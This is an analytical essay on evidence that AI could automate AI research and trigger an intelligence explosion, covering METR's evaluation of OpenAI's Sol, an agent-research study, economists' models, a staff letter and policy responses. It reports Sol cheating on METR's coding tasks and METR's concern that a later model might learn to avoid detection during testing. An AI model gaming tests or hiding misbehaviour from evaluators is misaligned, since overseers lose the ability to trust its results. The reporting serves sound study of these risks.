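Much of the trouble came from the long tasks, several of which had no attempts left once METR removed those that involved cheating. If the cheating attempts count as failures, Sol's success rate drops to half on tasks of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes raises that estimate to nearly seven working weeks, far longer than any task in the test, because Sol then rarely fails. Excluding them leaves very little data on long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

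METR normally counts cheating as failure. That seems right for judging whether a model could do research, because a faked result is worse than useless to a researcher, but it may understate what Sol could have done without cheating. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. A company that wanted to impress investors could have published only the largest, so it helps to have someone else do the scoring.

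METR still judged that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models. The inference is reasonable but indirect, and the benchmark scores came from OpenAI. The trend is also more useful for ruling out a sudden leap than for estimating how far away full automation is. METR's judgement doesn't automatically apply to the more capable models OpenAI has released since.

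### Handing an agent a whole project

Coding tasks with hidden tests leave out much of what researchers do, such as deciding what evidence would settle a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to test this kind of work too. They gave an AI agent the central question of a strong paper that wasn't yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. The paper's own authors, who had spent months on the question, then graded the result as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

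They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the top AI conferences. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting changes in the kind of data given to a model that analyses tables. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and full access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed the problems they met, except for one bug in the agent software that the team had to patch. This was better than most of the collaborators had predicted. Before the runs, nine of the eleven had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the research was poor. The graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

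Both agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' early ideas, and then abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried several ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that no signal inside the model would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

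These results don't contradict OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern, because an intern has a supervisor, and a supervisor who checked on the persona project after five hours might have saved it. They are more relevant to the March 2028 target, which would require an agent to notice on its own that a project was failing. They also help explain why Claude agents did so well on Anthropic's supervision problem in April, where a score made it obvious when an idea wasn't working.

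There were only five runs: two pilots, two that the authors graded, and a repeat of the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. The repeat showed most of the same failures, although Sol mismanaged its budget differently, spending all of it in just over two days. Two graded papers can't establish a success rate. Even if agents succeeded on a third of such questions, they would fail both times in 44% of two-question experiments.

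Bias is possible too. The graders were co-authors of the study, had their own preferred answers, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement isn't imminent. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed all this and published the reviews. Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

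Sol behaved better here than in METR's test. It registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result when it could have invented a positive one. METR had suggested that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a high cheating rate on coding tests may not reliably predict how the same model would behave on a research project.

### How strong the loop would have to be

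Agents that can't finish a project alone may still speed up the people who use them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists, two of them at METR, tried to calculate whether this could be enough to cause a "self-sustaining acceleration" (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). AI progress would then keep speeding up even if developers stopped adding staff and computing power.

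Their condition multiplies three quantities and asks whether the product is greater than 1:

1. **Return to research:** how much algorithms improve when research effort increases. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1. In the long run, 1% more effort makes algorithms 1% more efficient.
2. **Return to better algorithms:** how much a model's capability increases when algorithms improve. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, they put this at about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
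3. **Return to capability:** how much research effort, in effect, one more point on the index adds. They have almost no direct evidence for this.

If the first two are 1 and 6.5, the third must exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%. If a new model scores one point higher and makes research 15% more productive, algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient. That gain is worth roughly one more point, so the process can repeat without outside help.

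To estimate the actual return, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code and the Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. They assume that AI wasn't yet making engineers faster at that time. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity in spring 2026, which is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, each new point leads to a little over half a point more, which in turn leads to about a third of a point, and the effect fades. Staff would have had to become about ten times as productive for the loop to sustain itself.

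The true return could be lower than 9%, since the fourfold figure is probably too high and labour is only one input to research. The calculation also pairs Opus 4.8's score with a productivity gain that staff reported for a different model, Mythos Preview. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the economists think the return has been rising, so the latest point may be worth more than earlier ones. The calculation also leaves out the extra revenue that better AI earns, which buys more chips. This second loop would strengthen the first, though more slowly.

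The return to research may be the least reliable number. Cunningham and colleagues mention a recent estimate that algorithms are becoming ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research effort were still only tripling, the threshold would fall to about 7% and the estimated 9% would exceed it. But effort has probably been growing faster too. In July OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would raise the threshold again, but nobody outside the developers knows by how much.

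So "not currently strong enough" is a best guess, and plausible changes to one input could reverse it. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". Watching the pace of progress might not settle the question either. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements can start to compound before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid for other reasons.

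Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow skills whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster. Those skills might improve very quickly without producing the judgement the agents lacked in the Kirgis study. In that case, the public could see spectacular results in mathematics and software while AI improved much more slowly at messier work.

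### Naam's estimate and the replies

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, thinks an explosion is much further off. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on Noah Smith's blog, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The economists' central numbers imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Both estimates are based mostly on public data, and such a large gap between them suggests that the public data can't settle the question.

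Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam as arguing, in part, that OpenAI's task data show AI automating only short pieces of research. The high rate of human intervention in tasks of four to eight hours supports him. But the same data show success rates generally rising between January and July, and OpenAI's November figures, which came after Naam wrote, show agents completing far more of these tasks unaided than in March. The data are good evidence of what agents could do last summer, but much weaker evidence of how long AI will remain limited to short pieces of research.

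Naam also argues that AI research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up, and that faster progress will need exponentially more computing power and money. These arguments don't depend on how well agents did in any particular month. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it requires more research spending than the one before.

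Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration has looked weaker since METR's November report on Anthropic's doubled pace. However, METR used the company's private version of the capabilities index and data that nobody else can inspect. Naam could reasonably ask to see the same acceleration in public measurements. He had also said he might be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

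The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies more directly that AI research is surprisingly similar to the mathematics that AI has recently become so good at, with many easy gains for anyone persistent enough to look for them. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and this year, he says, one solved a famous open problem in 88 hours. He expects AI to become good at improving itself just as suddenly.

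The main question is whether AI research has anything as reliable as a proof checker. A system can practise mathematics millions of times because a computer can check each proof. Many AI research experiments take longer to run, and it may be unclear whether their results matter. Kirgis and colleagues found a hint that AI reviewers could do the checking, since the agents' own reviewer found many of the same faults as the human graders. But both papers it reviewed were bad, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one.

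### What the companies let outsiders see

OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol that seems to have lacked its usual safeguards, and access to the model's raw chain of thought. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR had accepted the same terms when it evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says it understood the review of its Sol post to be about protecting confidential details, and that it didn't change any conclusions because of it. It also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

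Kirgis and colleagues used models that any customer could buy, so they didn't need a company's approval to publish. But they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research. This restriction may well be good for safety, though it also prevents independent researchers from checking how far the best models have come in the area those researchers most want to test.

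Outside researchers could still compare a company's statements with one another. OpenAI advertised in July that Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the company's 81-page safety report doesn't mention this.

Cunningham and colleagues lacked data more than they lacked models. They found no public figures on what share of research spending goes on running AI agents, although their calculation depends on it. They ask companies to publish how research spending divides between staff, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also ask for a survey that would cost a company almost nothing, in which research managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The answers would help show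 whether a shortage of chips would hold back even a very large number of automated researchers.

The commitments of September 2026 could give outsiders a much better view inside the companies. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators from independent organisations, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. METR's November report on Anthropic seems to be the main public result so far. Internal data let METR rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration that began in late 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Public data would not have been enough to separate these causes.

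The report persuaded people who had already seen the companies' own figures. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward in response, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published new predictions of very rapid progress. thezvi agrees with the direction of these changes but asks why anyone needed three people from METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. One reason to want outside confirmation is that both companies were raising money at the time. Still, because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important evidence.

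There doesn't seem to be a comparable report from inside OpenAI yet. In June, METR gave a reason why one would be valuable. It found Sol's cheating partly reassuring, because the misbehaviour was fairly obvious and OpenAI had caught and reported similar incidents itself. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR said it would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection, and that pre-release testing could not rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

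## Warnings signed by company staff and outside scientists

METR depends on AI companies for access but doesn't speak for them. Two other warnings from 2026 are harder to classify as coming from inside or outside the companies. More than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July. A September paper had 22 authors, including some of the best-known university scientists in the field and senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

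### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter of a few sentences, was published on 28 July. The signatories write that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They find it hard to predict how much this would speed up AI, but see a real risk that capabilities will advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may therefore need the option of buying time, they argue, but competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

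The signatories cite the companies' belief that automated research is close without vouching for it, so the letter isn't independent evidence for that belief. OpenAI had announced the goal nine months earlier, and competitors could learn little more about it from the letter, which is consistent with the claim that such warnings are redundant.

The letter was notable for who signed it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of signers on the first day, and Willison later quoted a total of 1,324. They worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines, among others, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Leike, who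 once led OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher and now works at Anthropic.

OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, according to the statement thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement on the need for such tools, including the ability to slow development. Endorsing the letter didn't require either company to change anything it was doing. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had met its intern goal and kept the March 2028 date.

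thezvi thinks the letter won so much support because of its careful wording. The signatories wrote of "pacing" rather than a pause, asked for preparation rather than immediate action, and didn't spell out the worst dangers. People who disagreed about whether to slow down now could all sign. This also limits what the long list of names can tell anyone. Over a thousand employees thought the world should have a way to slow AI, but many of them may not have wanted to use it yet. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said the world had to coordinate to slow it down.

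John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed for a different reason. He wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Knowledge is common when everyone has it and knows that everyone else has it. This matters in the version of Conitzer's game where each player does best by matching its rival, because a company that would like to hold off won't do so unless it expects the others to. A letter could change that expectation even if it contained no new facts about AI. The benefit was probably modest, since employees can't commit their employers and rivals couldn't verify what any company would do.

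### The 22-author paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026) examines whether the acceleration that worried the letter's signatories could happen. Its co-authors include Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind modern AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks.

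According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, all 22 people who wrote the paper did so in a personal capacity. The affiliations on the paper understate the companies' involvement. Dawn Song is listed only under the University of California, Berkeley, although she had signed the July letter as a vice-president at Meta. Counting her and an economist who works partly for Anthropic, at least five of the 22 had ties to a company that develops AI.

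Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips need factories.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (short chunks of text) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model produces when working on a research task for up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models. It also seems to count all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, much of which serves customers.

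Whether such a workforce would keep accelerating progress depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues write *A* for the quality of AI software, λ for how much extra research labour helps, and β for how much harder progress becomes as software improves. After full automation, research labour grows in proportion to *A*, because better software supplies more or better AI researchers. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A* raised to the power λ − β, so if λ is larger than β, every improvement makes the next one come faster. They also write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β.

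Historical data from three areas of AI research give average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. At these values, each doubling of software quality would multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast after about 17 months.

The five-week figure is the paper's most striking number, but it is fragile. With the same inputs, software quality becomes infinite about two months later, the kind of result that Ord doubts anyone takes literally. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down in the limit, and the five-week figure comes from close to that limit, when software would already be more than 300 times as good as today's. The figure illustrates how quickly progress could compound and shouldn't be read as a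 forecast.

The data are uncertain too. The central estimates of *r* in the three areas run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1, where progress would gradually fade. Computing power also grew rapidly during the period the data cover, so some gains credited to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. Chan and colleagues also give reasons the estimates might be too low, such as leaving out improvements that developers make to a model after its initial training.

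Diminishing returns are only one possible obstacle, and the evidence on the others is thinner:

| Possible obstacle | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments | Mixed. An explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs, but nobody knows whether they do |
| Data | Internet text will grow too slowly after 2028. AI can practise on tasks with checkable results, but other fields may need slow real-world tests |
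| Tasks that are hard to automate | Indirect. In one theoretical model, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes them |
| Slow processes | No direct evidence. Training runs can take three months or more |

Chan and colleagues conclude that "a coherent pathway" to an explosion fits the existing evidence. They accept Cunningham and colleagues' finding that productivity gains haven't yet reached the threshold, but add that newer systems are probably approaching it. The conclusion is fairly modest, and the case for acting on it depends heavily on how bad an explosion could be. They mention threats arriving faster than defences, people losing control of AI, and one state or company becoming too powerful for anyone to check.

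### Months-long projects by mid-2028

Chan and colleagues also write that "some tentative extrapolations" of recent trends suggest AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They explain in a note that METR's time horizon doubled roughly every seven months at first but has doubled about every three months since 2024, and that they extended the faster trend.

The projection depends heavily on the choice of trend. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours in June 2026. If that doubles every three months, it reaches about 2,900 hours by June 2028, or roughly 17 months of full-time work. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches about 120 hours, or three weeks. METR didn't consider the starting figure robust.

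METR's test also consists of coding tasks, so a model with a horizon of several months might still fail at an open-ended project like those Kirgis and colleagues set. The date is therefore tentative. It is close to OpenAI's March 2028 target, but this only weakly supports the target, because OpenAI's researchers can see the same trend.

Most of the paper's evidence on how much research AI already does comes from the companies, including Anthropic's figures for code and research and Google's statement that AI is used in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas. Hinton and Bengio, as outsiders, couldn't check these figures any better than other readers could. Their judgement that the figures are worth taking seriously is useful to a reader who suspects marketing, but it doesn't independently confirm them.

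### Measures to consider

Chan and colleagues are firm about three priorities for governments, which are to find out how far companies have automated research, to develop ways of steering and limiting an explosion, and to prepare society for one. They are more cautious about specific measures, most of which they say policymakers "should consider". These include:

- standard reports to governments and independent auditors on automation, the pace of progress and incidents
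- independent evaluation of AI systems before a company uses them internally
- limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period
- ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres
- isolated networks for certain tests and uses of automated research systems
- methods for checking whether companies and countries comply with any agreement to slow down

The July signatories had asked for tools without describing them, so this list adds something new. Pachocki and Clark put their names to a paper that raises the possibility of compulsory outside checks on their own employers. Unlike the signatories, Chan and colleagues discuss how governments could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one. This discussion partly answers Le Pogam's complaint that Amodei said much more about controlling AI than about controlling officials.

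The paper also uses the competition framing that Karnofsky worried about. Chan and colleagues warn that an explosion could turn a state's modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals might attack first to prevent this. They want governments to consider stating whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated research. A defence official could take the warning as a reason to get ahead, though it also implies that getting ahead may be dangerous.

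### How the accounts changed the claims

Several accounts made the two warnings sound stronger than they were. Gold's CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), opens by saying that staff had urged the US government to slow AI development, although it later quotes the actual request. Fortune was more precise than it had been about Anthropic's June report, writing that the signatories wanted tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also makes clear that the signatories weren't calling for a stop or a pause.

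Some press coverage dropped the paper's hedges. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, wrote for Axios that models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion, where the paper has "could", though he reported further down that its authors considered this far from certain. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, dropped the word "tentative" and reported that AI could automate most complex, months-long research projects within two years. The headline of 董's *"AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文* gives the five-week figure without its conditions, though the article supplies them. Stan kept "tentative" and stayed close to the original.

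GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, exaggerated OpenAI's results in its summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* It says OpenAI had reported systems "routinely" completing research tasks that would take staff days, but according to OpenAI's own figures, its agents often needed human help even with tasks of four to eight hours. 董 repeated the claim about frequent success and attributed it to the paper, which doesn't contain it. GovAI also lists "a speed limit on capabilities growth" as a measure governments should urgently prioritise, but the paper presents such limits as one thing to consider.

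These changes all make an explosion sound more certain and more imminent. Such a version might alarm legislators more effectively, but it might also persuade a potential racer that there is little time left to join. Careful wording in the original can't prevent that effect.

### What governments did

Security incidents were happening at the same time as the warnings, so the warnings may not account for everything that governments did afterwards. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face a week before the letter came out. On the day of the letter, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) connects that remark with the attack, the first security breach that Altman said he had felt "viscerally". His change of tone is therefore better evidence of the attack's effect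 than of the letter's.

Senator Bernie Sanders invited members of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) lists the speakers announced beforehand). Asked afterwards how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton said "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which cites NBC News. He went further than the July letter, saying that AI was now designing better AI and that "we need to slow down".

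The briefing was closed, so public knowledge of it comes mainly from what attendees told reporters as they left. SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026) reports that almost all attendees were Democrats. The only Republican, Senator John Kennedy, said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species would be worth taking seriously. He didn't think Congress was ready to attempt a global solution. Senator Elizabeth Warren said there were only a few minutes left to get meaningful control of AI agents. Sanders said that urgency was growing among his colleagues, though he had organised the briefing and had his own bill to promote, which would ban superintelligence.

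Other activity in Congress was more clearly a response to the Hugging Face attack. SBS attributes renewed talks between party leaders and committees to interest in regulation after the attack. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded to it with an "AI kill switch" bill, which would require developers of powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down and set up a way for the government to order a shutdown. Kennedy tried to pass a separate kill-switch bill quickly by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Hinton himself cited the attack, calling it a "little Chernobyl". The attack probably made legislators more willing to listen to him, and he could explain why it might be a sign of something worse, so the effect of his warning is difficult to separate from the effect of the attack.

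The 22-author paper can't have started the dialogue with China on AI, which the United States announced on 25 September, three days before the paper came out. Nor can it have started the voluntary accord on AI safety that Trump and several technology companies signed on 29 September, the day after the paper, because the accord must already have been in preparation. The July letter, which had asked for an international effort, came early enough to contribute, but so did the Hugging Face attack, and the order of events doesn't show which of them mattered. Trump still refused to slow AI down, which Hinton had demanded, and as far as the voluntary accord shows, he hadn't accepted the paper's case for compulsory checks either.

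Hinton kept pressing the argument after the paper came out. According to 董, he wrote on X on 3 October that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon. The speed limit that Amodei proposed at the end of November is broadly similar to the limits that Chan and colleagues had suggested considering. Casar's reply to Amodei links a warning to a politician's response more directly than either the accord or the dialogue does, and that warning came from the head of a frontier developer.

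## Who would still learn something from an outside warning

An idea can be public for decades without affecting many people's plans, as Hinton's remark about the intelligence explosion suggests. Bostrom's definition of an attention hazard covers such ideas. The French fission note of 1939 and the alarm about anthrax each influenced people who had already heard of the weapon.

An outside warning is therefore redundant only for an audience that has already paid so much attention to automated AI researchers that another warning would barely change how much the idea affects its plans. Anyone can look up OpenAI's target dates, but the groups that might join a race, or try to stop one, have paid very different amounts of attention.

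### Frontier developers

Google DeepMind was openly using AI to improve AI five months before OpenAI set its dates. In May 2025 it announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improves algorithms, including those for training the models it runs on, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Google's Gemini models propose algorithms, an automatic test scores them, and the system carries the best ones forward, according to a July 2026 commentary in the Economic Observer, a Chinese newspaper.

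The EA Crux Project's wiki page *Self-Improvement and Recursive Enhancement* credits AlphaEvolve with a 23% speedup in kernels used to train Gemini and with freeing up 0.7% of Google's computing power. A kernel is a small program that performs one basic operation on a chip, so training as a whole would have sped up by less than 23%. These gains were modest, but Google was clearly already putting the idea of AI self-improvement into practice.

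That summer, OpenAI's Sebastien Bubeck said at the launch of GPT-5 that the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", in which each model helps to generate training data for the next. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was more alarmed in a November 2026 post. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he expected future models to be able to automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, and he warned that people might lose control. His post shows that the person in charge of Meta's AI is thinking about self-improving AI, though Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* cautions that it is one executive's assessment and doesn't prove that superintelligence is coming.

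Public statements can be marketing, so it helps to know what people inside the companies said in private. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, weeks before Altman announced his dates. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

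All seven company researchers said people regularly discussed recursive improvement at work. One said that even colleagues who don't believe in AGI discuss it, and another was impressed that the company's leaders raised the worries themselves. An outsider who stayed silent that summer to avoid giving these researchers ideas would not have withheld anything new to them.

Of the 25 researchers in the whole sample, 20 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other risk. Researchers in 17 interviews feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Six said that whoever automated research first might pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The competitive argument that Karnofsky didn't want to spread was therefore already familiar to some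 of the people best placed to act on it.

The sample was small and not random. Of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, 25 took part, and people who worried about the subject may have been more willing to discuss it. The share of all invitees who would have ranked the risk so highly could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the other 157 would have, to 97%, if all of them would have. Ten of the 25 came through personal connections or recommendations from earlier participants. Field identified the themes alone, and Claude classified the answers behind the study's charts.

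The finding about workplace discussions is less vulnerable to these problems than the 20-out-of-25 figure, because a worried researcher and an unworried one at the same company would both notice what their colleagues talk about. The finding comes from only seven people, but it is consistent with what the companies have since said and done.

A developer that has already decided to automate its research could still decide to do it faster. A general warning gives it little reason to hurry, because such a warning contains no news about rivals. METR's November report, however, gave Anthropic's competitors an outside estimate of the company's pace. If developers try to match their rivals, an estimate like this could affect them more than general warnings do. METR's report may well have been worth publishing despite that risk, but the claim that outside warnings are redundant is weaker for work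 that contains new facts.

The claim also depends on developers continuing to publish their goals and progress. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal and four expected a public release. Many thought that a release would help competitors and that the chips needed to serve customers would be more valuable for research. If companies also stopped publishing, new entrants and officials would hear about automated research mainly from outsiders, and they would learn more from an outside warning than they do now, when companies publicize their goals themselves.

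### Academics

The academics in the study knew about recursive improvement too, but they often said they had given it little thought. One doctoral student didn't think most AI researchers considered the problem. Another said raising it could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although the same ideas circulated freely in Silicon Valley. A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where someone who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough.

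This is almost purely a case of people knowing an idea but not attending to it. Other academics had probably thought about it even less, because Field and colleagues recruited partly by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion" and by approaching participants in related workshops.

Academics also had substantive objections. Sixteen of the 25 interviewees, including some outside universities, doubted the feedback loop because of technical limits, such as computing power and data. Many distinguished between carrying out an experiment and having an idea worth testing. One doctoral student argued that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the few research ideas that will matter, so a model has little to learn from. Drawing attention to this disagreement can't settle it, but a warning might persuade a few more academics to investigate.

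Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, lists three of his interviewees' explanations for the divide. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join AI companies, those inside have watched progress beat expectations, and companies have investors to impress. The first two would leave academics underinformed, while the third would justify them in discounting what they hear. Two interviewees clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive improvement, so Field slightly overstates the agreement when he writes that they don't disagree about whether it is possible.

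By August 2026 Field thought the topic was gaining ground in academia. His example was an April workshop on "AI with Recursive Self-Improvement" at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. According to the workshop's website, recursive self-improvement was "no longer a speculative vision" and was becoming a concrete problem in building systems. The organisers included people from universities, ByteDance, Tencent, Meta and Google DeepMind, and Tencent and Meta sponsored the workshop.

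The workshop accepted 110 papers. Judging by the titles in ICLR's *Accepted Papers*, many were about much narrower topics than AI building its successor, such as better recommender systems, clinical reasoning or robot control. One talk listed in ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026) came closer. It was about whether AI agents can automate post-training, the later stages of training a language model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey published that July, covers a similarly wide range, from models that revise their own answers to AI that conducts AI research. A large workshop on RSI is therefore stronger evidence that academics have taken up the term than that they expect an intelligence explosion.

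Before the workshop took place, David Krueger, a co-author of the interview study, told the online magazine Foom that it was "unconscionable" and that researchers were treating RSI like some arcane maths problem. His warning probably didn't make the topic much more dangerous, since the organisers already expected more than 500 people to attend.

Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, accepted that they could have emphasised safety more clearly. He defended the broad programme, arguing that RSI was still at an early stage, and said that work on safety would be very welcome. The official ICLR abstract lists five themes for the workshop, none of them safety, while the website lists six, including "alignment, security, and safety". If the organisers added the sixth after criticism like Krueger's, the warning shifted some attention to the danger. However, it isn't clear which came first, and only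 a handful of the accepted papers have titles that are plainly about safety.

Few university groups could afford to train a frontier model, so extra attention from academics would do harm mainly through the methods they publish and the students who take jobs at companies. Academics could also do much of the safety research that still needs doing. On balance, they seem worth warning, even though a warning could still draw more of their attention to the subject.

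### Start-ups and their investors

Public interest in RSI surged in June 2026, eight months after OpenAI set its dates. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the phrase "erupted on social media" after Anthropic published its figures on AI-written code. The article cites the Japanese company Sakana AI, which launched an RSI Lab, as an example of organisations taking advantage of the interest. It also quotes the technology analyst Michael Spencer, who noticed that the latest very large seed rounds (the first major investments in new companies) had gone to start-ups focused on RSI.

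Anthropic's report had a visible effect even though its subject was already well known, which suggests that OpenAI's announcement hadn't used up the available attention. But Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its report contained striking new numbers about its own work that an outside critic wouldn't have had. The investments also probably took longer to arrange than the social media reaction lasted, so the report may have contributed more to the publicity than to the investments.

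A warning is unlikely to tempt founders. Mechanize, for example, is a start-up that wants to enable the complete automation of software engineering. Its co-founder Ege Erdil told Transformer in 2025 that fully automating AI research would be vastly harder than the simple programming tasks that models were then failing to do alone. Another co-founder, Matthew Barnett, said in 2026 that shortages of data and computing power were obstacles to RSI. These founders can think there is money in automating programmers' work without believing in an explosion, so telling them about one gives them no obvious new motive.

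Investors deciding which start-ups to fund have less settled views, and Kokotajlo's worry about sales pitches applies to them. Nobody seems to have measured how much investment has shifted in this way because of warnings. Investors can already quote Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta on the importance of AI that improves AI, so one more critic probably has little effect on them, though probably more than on someone who already runs such a company.

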